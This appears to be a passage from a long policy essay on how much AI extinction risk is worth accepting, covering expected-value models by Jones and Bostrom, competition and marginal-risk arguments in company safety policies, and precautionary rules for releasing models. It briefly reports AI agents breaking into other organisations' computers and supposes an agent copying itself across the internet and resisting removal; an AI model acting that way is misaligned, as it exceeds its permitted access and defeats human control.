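In a second model, Jones weighs faster growth from AI against a one-off risk of extinction, and adds the possibility that a successful AI also cures diseases. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite, with and without a halving of the death rate.

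| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, longer lives matter far more than wealth. Extra consumption soon adds little value, but in this model an extra year of healthy life keeps its value and offsets the years that extinction would take away. In the simplest case, a planner who cared only about total years of life would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan.

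The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on whether AI lowers the death rate as well as raising growth. Christiano estimates a 15% risk of losing control of AI in the next three years. If losing control meant extinction, that would be three times the acceptable risk for 10% growth at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would be about twice Christiano's estimate.

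Including future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the simplified version, they make no difference if AI leaves every generation ten times richer than it would otherwise have been, because the gain and the loss grow in proportion. But suppose economic growth would make later generations just as rich without AI, so that only the present generation gains. With a risk aversion of 2 and 99 later generations of the same size, the loss from extinction is 6 for the present generation and 6.9 for each later one, while the total gain from success is only 0.9. The break-even risk then falls from 13% to 0.13%.

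Jones finds the same effect when he gives the future more weight. The acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the planner stops discounting the future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In the 91% case, the planner discounts the future at a net 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, because fewer people die. A constant yearly benefit is worth that benefit divided by the discount rate, so the future is worth eleven times as much with AI. The planner would therefore accept a risk of up to ten-elevenths, or 91%, to get it.

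That 91% depends on AI being the only way to halve the death rate. If ordinary medicine would halve it in 50 years anyway, AI would only bring the improvement forward, and the acceptable risk would fall for the same reason it fell for consumption. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify lower limits.

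### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much of the early work on why human extinction would be so bad for future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what would be best for people alive today, leaving those generations out. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

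In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that launching the system kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

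Society could also wait while researchers made the system safer. Bostrom weighs the fall in risk from each year of waiting against the people who would die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. His formula implies that society should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk started at 50% and research cut it by 10% a year, society should launch after about nine years, when the risk had fallen to about 19%. If research halved the risk every year, society should wait about four years, until the risk was about 3%.

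The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is lower because most deaths happen at older ages. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, using the actual death rate of about 0.8% lowers the risk at which society should launch from 19% to about 6%. This is still a very high risk, but the correction favours waiting considerably longer.

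Bostrom's more detailed versions allow for discounting, a better quality of life after a successful launch, and people valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. These assumptions change the best delay, but it usually remains fairly short. He also expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists for researchers to study directly. He therefore often recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier also found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

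Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He also lists ways a pause could do harm, such as moving AI development to secret military projects or creating an enforcement system that becomes oppressive.

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that such disclaimers don't excuse the choice of what to calculate first, since policymakers may act on the version that leaves future people out. He also doubts that most people share the preferences in the model. He expects that most, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, which a patient normally gives before surgery.

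Participants in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly pointed out that many people want the world to continue after they die. A defender of the paper answered that governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or to living people in other countries. That is a fair description of politics, but most people would probably want a government deciding whether to risk extinction to count the loss of all future generations.

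### When the expected loss is infinite

All these models put a finite number on the worst outcome. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) found that without such a limit, society's expected loss from a very unlikely catastrophe can be infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

The first of the theorem's two assumptions is that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. At a relative risk aversion of 2, each halving of consumption does twice as much harm as the one before. Utility falls by 1 unit when consumption drops to half its present level, by 2 more when it drops to a quarter, and by 4 more when it drops to an eighth.

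The second assumption concerns how quickly worse outcomes become less likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls by at least half. If each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before, the expected loss is 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 and so on, which adds up to 0.02. If each further halving is half as likely, the expected loss is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 and so on, which is infinite. Economists call a distribution fat-tailed when probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

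Weitzman's main contribution was to explain why a fat tail might be hard to avoid. Suppose scientists know that temperatures, or some other cause of harm, follow a bell curve. If they also know how wide the curve is, extreme outcomes quickly become so unlikely that they hardly matter. In practice, scientists have to estimate the width from limited observations. The curve might be much wider than they think, which makes extreme outcomes far more likely than their best estimate implies. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem. In the published article, Weitzman concluded that this effect could easily outweigh discounting, which had been the main dispute in climate economics.

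The economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem's conditions don't cover a wide range of uncertain situations. The theorem needs both a fat enough tail and strong enough risk aversion. In the example above, the loss becomes finite if extreme outcomes are a little less likely or if the harm has a limit. Nordhaus (2010) acknowledged that where the conditions hold, economists cannot use standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman (2011) explained that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technical details.

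The argument about limited data applies strongly to superintelligent AI, because nobody has observed one. The assumption of unlimited harm is less convincing. Jones gives death a utility of zero, so the most a person can lose is the value of their remaining life. With a 1% risk of extinction, each person's expected loss is then 1% of that value, which is large but finite. The total expected loss could still be infinite if there is no limit to the number of future people, or to how much worse than death an outcome could be.

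Limiting the harm makes the calculation possible again, but the choice of limit then determines the answer. With the fatter tail in the example, a limit of ten halvings of consumption gives an expected loss of 0.1, and a limit of twenty gives 0.2. There is no data from any economy near either limit.

Unlimited benefits, by contrast, can justify any risk short of certain extinction. This happens with logarithmic utility, which gives infinite consumption infinite value. Jones finds this result unappealing and prefers a utility function with an upper limit. If the possible harm and the possible benefit are both infinite, the net expected value is undefined.

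### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Even finite numbers can be large enough to dominate an expected value calculation. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them raises the expected deaths from a one in a million risk of extinction from 8,000 to 10 billion. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes estimates that include simulated people throughout the universe and reach 10⁵⁸. With that many lives at stake, even the 10⁻³⁰ risk that Häggström would ignore amounts to 10²⁸ expected deaths. Häggström now regards the argument from distant generations as an impractical detour when many people alive today might die.

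Ignoring tiny probabilities also has drawbacks, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in a 2024 paper. In a version of their argument, a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99% chance of ten years, which seems an excellent trade. Each later offer multiplies her chance by 0.99 and the number of years by ten. After 1,000 swaps, she has about a one in 23,000 chance of living for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years and will otherwise die at once.

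Each swap raises the expected value. If she accepts them all, she gives up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. If she refuses at some point, she is timid, because she turns down a vastly better prize to avoid a very small extra risk. The only other possibility is that she thinks each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, in which case her preferences don't form a consistent ranking.

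In Jones's preferred utility function, the value of consumption has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a limited risk. At a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who already consumed 1,000 times as much as people do today would refuse infinite consumption if it carried a 0.015% risk of death. A ceiling seems sensible for money, because no one can use unlimited wealth, but it is harder to defend for lives. If the harm from deaths also had a ceiling, and one disaster had brought the total close to it, a decision-maker would do almost nothing to stop a second disaster as large as the first.

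The paradox matters most for extremely small probabilities, and Christiano's 4% for the next year is not one of them. Dismissing an argument as "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God, is reasonable when the risk is 10⁻³⁰ but not when it is several per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is several per cent can reach a strong conclusion by counting only people alive today. The paradox becomes an obstacle when a regulator has to decide how small a risk is small enough, because an expected value calculation doesn't supply a point at which a probability stops mattering.

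### What the calculation can settle

Expected value is most useful for ruling out bad trades. At Jones's $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction costs $80 billion, so a model's benefits would have to exceed that. At a 2% risk, the cost is $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year. Jones's figure is an American one, too high for countries where people have less to spend on safety, but even a tenth of it gives a cost of $160 trillion. A slightly better coding assistant could not be worth a 2% risk on any plausible assumptions. A developer would have to show that this particular release would bring benefits on the scale of ending most disease.

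The benefit that counts is also only how much better releasing the model is than the best alternative, which may be to release a safer version later. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on when to pause, and said that with the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some cases. Because one programming mistake can change the advice, decision-makers should be wary of any conclusion that holds in only one model.

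A more basic objection is that an expected total doesn't show who bears the risk and who benefits. Suppose AI would multiply consumption by ten for only a tenth of the population, but everyone faced the risk of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, average utility would rise from 6 to 6.09. The gamble would then break even at an extinction risk of about 1.5%, even though nine-tenths of the population would face that risk for no benefit.

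People also differ in how much risk they would accept for the same benefit. Under the same assumptions, a tenfold increase in consumption would justify a risk of about 26% for someone who consumes half the American average, but only 6.5% for someone who consumes twice the average. Bostrom likewise finds that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier still. These results complicate the common assumption that only rich companies gain from taking the risk. Because people differ in this way, any single limit would allow more risk than some people would accept and less than others would.

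Cremer and Kemp criticise the study of existential risk for relying on values that most people may not hold. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome. A defender of expected value can reply that a government must still compare outcomes, and that it can give more weight to the worst off or tax the winners to compensate everyone else. Those measures can correct an unfair distribution of the benefits only if humanity survives, so the people who gain nothing from a release would need some other reason to accept the risk.

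## Does competition justify accepting more risk?

An expected value calculation compares releasing a model with the best alternative. A developer with close rivals may see little difference, because if it holds back, another company may build much the same system a few months later. A developer that considers only its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist if it alone held back, can accept a danger it would refuse if it had no competitors.

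### The case for staying in the race

Suppose two companies are racing to build a powerful system and each is equally likely to finish first. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if the careful company wins and 6% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 4%. If the careful company drops out, the careless one is certain to win and the risk rises to 6%. The careful company would also lose the revenue, staff and advanced models it needs for safety research, and governments would have less reason to listen to it.

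A careful company might also improve its rivals' safety practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. If this cut the careless company's risk from 6% to 4%, the total would fall to 3%.

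But a careful company can also make its rivals hurry. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race too. If the careful company's presence raised the careless one's risk from 6% to 10%, the total would be 6%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but believes Anthropic's record still justifies the strategy. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Google would have done without Anthropic, so outsiders can't check whether he is right.

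### How the argument entered company policy

In its original safety framework, Anthropic pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. It removed this pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

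Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it published the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only weak evidence for persuading others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. The old policy might also have required safeguards that no company could provide alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". The problem with the tests would have made the old pledge hard to apply even if Anthropic had no rivals.

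Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of a problem it expected to face later.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving AI that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, delaying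 if necessary. One careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both promises. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to doing so.

When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. This is a useful safeguard because a company that published only its marginal risk could make a very dangerous industry look safe.

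The framework that OpenAI is now rewriting allows it to change its safeguard requirements in response to a rival. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's.

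These conditions could permit a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 90%. OpenAI could reduce its own to 91% and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through nine times as many dangerous requests as before. It could argue that attackers would otherwise use the rival's model, so the overall risk had hardly changed. If every other careful company did the same, safeguards across the industry would fall close to the level of the least careful company's.

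### Five companies, one catastrophe

Suppose five companies are building the same system, and there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone, whether one company proceeds or all five do. If any one company stops, the other four still impose the 1% risk, so each can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. But if all five stopped, the risk would disappear, so together they impose the full 1%, or 80 million expected deaths.

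A limit on marginal risk therefore can't limit total risk. A regulator that allowed each company a marginal risk of one in a million would approve all five. It could instead divide the total among them by imagining that they join the race one at a time, in a random order. The first to join adds 1% and the rest add nothing. Each has a one in five chance of being first, so its average contribution is 0.2%. Economists call this average the Shapley value. The five shares add up to 1%, so the regulator could count them against a shared risk budget.

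The claim of zero marginal risk also depends on the danger being the same whoever proceeds. If each of the five companies' systems instead had an independent 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk would be 4.9%. If one company stopped, the total would fall to 3.9%, so that company's marginal risk would be nearly 1%.

Which case applies depends on the failure. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, releasing another may add little risk. Loss of control is different if it depends on how carefully each company trains and monitors its own systems. Amodei argues that it does, and this is his main reason for thinking that a careful company can do good. But if he is right, Anthropic's models also add their own risk, however careless its rivals are.

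A company's decision might also influence its rivals. If there were a 10% chance that one company's withdrawal would persuade the other four to stop, its marginal risk in the original example would be 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths. A company that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed leaves this risk out of its estimate.

Derek Parfit discusses a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On this view, the five companies wrong everyone they endanger, even though none of them could remove the danger alone.

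In 1973, Bernard Williams described a case closer to the careful company's. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but could take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only the consequences count, George should probably accept. Williams used the case to argue that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that comparing outcomes leaves this out.

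A defender of the careful company can reply that George's refusal would protect his conscience but leave the weapons' victims worse off. This is a serious reply, but it only justifies taking the job to slow the work down, not working as fast as the zealot or opposing a ban on the weapons. Likewise, a company that proceeds only because its rivals would proceed anyway has good reason to support a law that stops every company.

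### What a race does to safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

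Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit cut. Each extra win is worth e × s to it, the difference between winning and letting an equally safe rival win. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. These effects balance when:

e × s/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

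(If this exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety.) Now suppose everyone knows all the teams' capabilities, and the most capable team leads the next by Δ. The leader can then set its safety level no higher than Δ/e, because if it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The table shows the average risk of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
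|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, because each is less likely to win and so loses less by being reckless. Knowing each other's capabilities also increases the danger, since a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. Less enmity greatly reduces the danger. For example, two teams with unknown capabilities would both choose full safety if they valued a rival's safe victory half as much as their own.

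The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and don't estimate the risk from AI. The model also leaves out agreements between teams. Companies that agree to slow down need to share some information so that each can check that the others are complying. The result on knowledge is therefore a reason for companies to be careful about advertising their capabilities, but not a reason to hide their safety practices from inspectors.

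### Companies that held back

In 2026 both leading companies held back without waiting for a rival. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in affected even how its chief executive, Sam Altman, saw the race. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said this put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, the Greek site InfoCom reported.

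Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not show that investors don't punish caution.

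These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition makes every unilateral pause impossible, but weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year or give up a system it could not make safe. OpenAI had reasons of its own to stop, because its agents had already broken into other organisations' computers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one.

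Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from every company. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. The gap gives a rough idea of how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept alone and how much it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

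### Attempts to slow everyone down

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). The statement shows that many people at the competing companies see a need for coordination. But signing it required little sacrifice from them, and it didn't commit their employers to stop.

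Companies that agreed with each other to slow down might break competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the companies that working together on safety would attract antitrust scrutiny. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty discourages this kind of cooperation.

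In September, Amodei proposed three steps in response to this competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the others need coordination. Amodei thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

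WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with Amodei. Their support weakens the assumption that rivals would carry on regardless of what a careful company did. It doesn't show that they would keep an agreement, and Amodei argues that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

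In late November he therefore called for legislation. Besides the waiting period and embedded evaluators, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, and outside testing that could block dangerous models. His proposal would also let regulators stop companies from training or deploying models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Altman and OpenAI's president proposed common limits on superintelligence the same day, but did not explain how to enforce them.

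A company relying on marginal risk ought to support Amodei's proposals, since they would bind its rivals too. But an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress was much narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. The bill Anthropic now lobbies for will be better evidence of its position than either essay.

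President Trump rejected the September appeal. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and argued that the United States must not lose its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". The second argument is the careful company's argument applied to countries, with China as the rival that won't stop. It is strongest where the danger is military defeat, but a country that builds a system and permanently loses control of it doesn't win anything.

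Even if we accept the argument, it leaves some room for caution. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A delay shorter than that would not lose the lead, but the extra year or two he wants probably would unless China also slowed down. He hopes to widen the lead with tighter controls on chip exports. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this plan with a recent two-player model in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut.

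The president's position also affects the companies' excuse for taking risks. A federal law could bind all American developers at once, and they could then no longer justify a risk by pointing to one another. In July, members of both parties introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Until Congress passes something like it, each company can still say that the others would proceed even if it stopped.

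## Would a precautionary rule do better?

A law binding every developer would remove the excuse that rivals will proceed anyway, but legislators would still have to decide what to forbid. They could forbid any release whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Applying that test to loss of control would require a probability that informed people put anywhere from close to zero to around 90%. A precautionary rule instead restricts an action because it could cause serious harm, without waiting for proof or a reliable probability. Precautionary rules differ, and some would permit a release that others would forbid.

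### Weak and strong versions

Precautionary rules come from health and environmental policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the demand for them partly to cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease. By the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

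The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, a government facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government that followed it could not dismiss Christiano's warning merely because he had no proof, but could still reject a pause as too expensive. Those who want a restriction would still have to argue for it.

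Strong precautionary rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists took this position on environmental hazards in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, applies the same idea to AI. It puts the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross certain lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

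The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case, which is roughly the present position on loss of control. A weak precautionary rule would let a developer proceed unless somebody makes a case for stopping it, while a strong rule would require it to stop. Price puts the heavier burden on whoever dismisses a warning of disaster, and points out that other institutions also set the burden according to which mistake would be worse. A criminal court demands strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is so bad, while an emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing a real heart attack.

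A strong rule needs a standard of proof as well as a burden of proof, but the wording of most strong versions leaves the standard open. If "convincingly" meant a proof that left no doubt, no developer could release a frontier model, and probably no airline could have flown a jet.

### Versions made for catastrophes

The simplest rule for very bad outcomes is maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. It leads to absurd choices if applied to every decision. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that under maximin, someone with a dreary job in New York should refuse a much better one in Chicago if taking it meant flying there, because the plane might crash.

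In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argues that decision-makers should use maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls. They must have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives whose worst outcomes are unacceptable. Gardiner also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by inventing a disaster.

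In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, which is the reasoning behind the value of waiting. When a harm is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Sunstein's practical reasons for this are that people tend to underrate the expected loss from unlikely disasters and that politicians tend to postpone precautions that cost money now and help only much later. He accepts maximin in some cases where regulators can't assign probabilities, but worries about how much they might give up to eliminate the worst case.

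Nassim Taleb and four co-authors proposed a stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). It covers only activities that risk ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, and bans them unless their supporters can show that they are safe. In their view, the rule didn't cover nuclear power, because an accident harms a limited area, but it did cover genetically modified crops, because altered plants might spread through ecosystems worldwide. The rule wouldn't cover an AI agent that could at worst delete its users' files, but it probably would cover one that could copy itself across the internet and resist removal.

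The ruin rule is vulnerable because a person applying it must first decide whether a path to ruin is realistic, and two people who accept the rule can disagree completely about that. Its proponents use genetically modified crops as their example, but most of the scientific bodies that have reviewed the approved ones consider them about as safe as ordinary crops.

### Three rules for one release

Suppose a developer has a model with a 95% chance of being safe. The developer can release it now, delay it for further work, or abandon it. The figures below are invented, and they assign larger losses to delay than the earlier example of waiting did. Delay reduces the benefit people get from a safe model, and if the model is dangerous, the developer loses what it spent finding that out.

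| Choice | If the model is safe (95%) | If it is dangerous (5%) | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 | −1,000 |
| Delay | 40 | −20 | 37 | −20 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that maximises expected value releases the model, because 45 is more than 37 or 0. One that follows maximin abandons it, because the worst case is then 0, while either other choice could end in a loss. A developer can also exclude any choice that might end in catastrophe and then take the best of those that remain. If a loss of 1,000 counts as a catastrophe and a loss of 20 doesn't, this developer delays.

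The case for release depends on very precise numbers. Delay would have the higher expected value if the chance of danger were 5.8% instead of 5%, or if the loss from a dangerous model were a little over 1,160 instead of 1,000. No current method can measure the risk of a frontier model that precisely. Following the exclusion rule means delaying on either side of these thresholds, and if the original figures are right, this lowers expected value by only 8 units.

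Maximin gives up far more value, because it counts the possible loss of 20 and ignores the 95% chance of gaining 40. Gardiner's conditions give a reason to avoid release, since its worst case is unacceptable, but they would not support abandoning the model here. The worst case under delay is tolerable, and people would presumably care about a gain of 40 if it included new medicines. Once release is ruled out, the developer can choose between delaying and abandoning by comparing the gains and losses.

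Like a literal ban on risking ruin, the exclusion rule gives the wrong answer when the danger is tiny. If the model had a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, excluding release would give up about 60 units to avoid an expected loss of one millionth of a unit. So the rule also needs a limit on the total risk from all releases, which somebody must still choose. But a regulator who only has to judge whether a risk is above or below 1% needs much less information than one who has to tell 5% from 5.8%.

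### When every choice could end in disaster

The example has so far assumed that abandoning the model is completely safe. Suppose instead that terrorists might release an engineered disease that only advanced AI could stop in time. If the developer abandons the model, the chance of this catastrophe is 2%. If it delays release, the chance is 0.3%, because the disease might strike before the model is ready or the model might never prove usable. If it releases the model now, the AI stops any such disease, but the model itself has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

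| Choice | Worst case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −1,000 | 5% |
| Delay | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| Abandon | −1,000 | 2% |

Maximin now gives no guidance, because every choice has the same worst case and the rule ignores whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 0.3%. Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes would favour the most dangerous choice, because release has only one possible outcome besides catastrophe, a gain of 100.

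Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong precautionary principles in general. He argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they are paralysing because every choice carries risks, so they forbid every choice. He thinks they seem to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone worried about losing control of a superintelligence may not think about the pandemic, or vice versa.

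The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in 2015 with a test of proportionality. The test first requires consistency, so a version of the principle can't recommend a precaution it would also forbid. If the evidence for the pandemic is as good as the evidence for loss of control, and the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify acting, then abandoning the model and releasing it both fail the test. Decision-makers should then raise the standard until it distinguishes between the choices. With a limit of a 1% chance of catastrophe, only delay passes. The test then requires efficiency, which means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass.

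A stricter limit might rule out every choice, as a limit of one in 1,000 would for the three in the table. Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear deterrence, proposed that people who can't avoid the possibility of disaster should choose whatever makes it least likely. His rule again favours delay, and it doesn't require exact probabilities. A regulator who thought the risk was between 2% and 20% for release and below 1% for delay could rank them with confidence. If those ranges overlapped, the regulator would need better evidence or some other rule.

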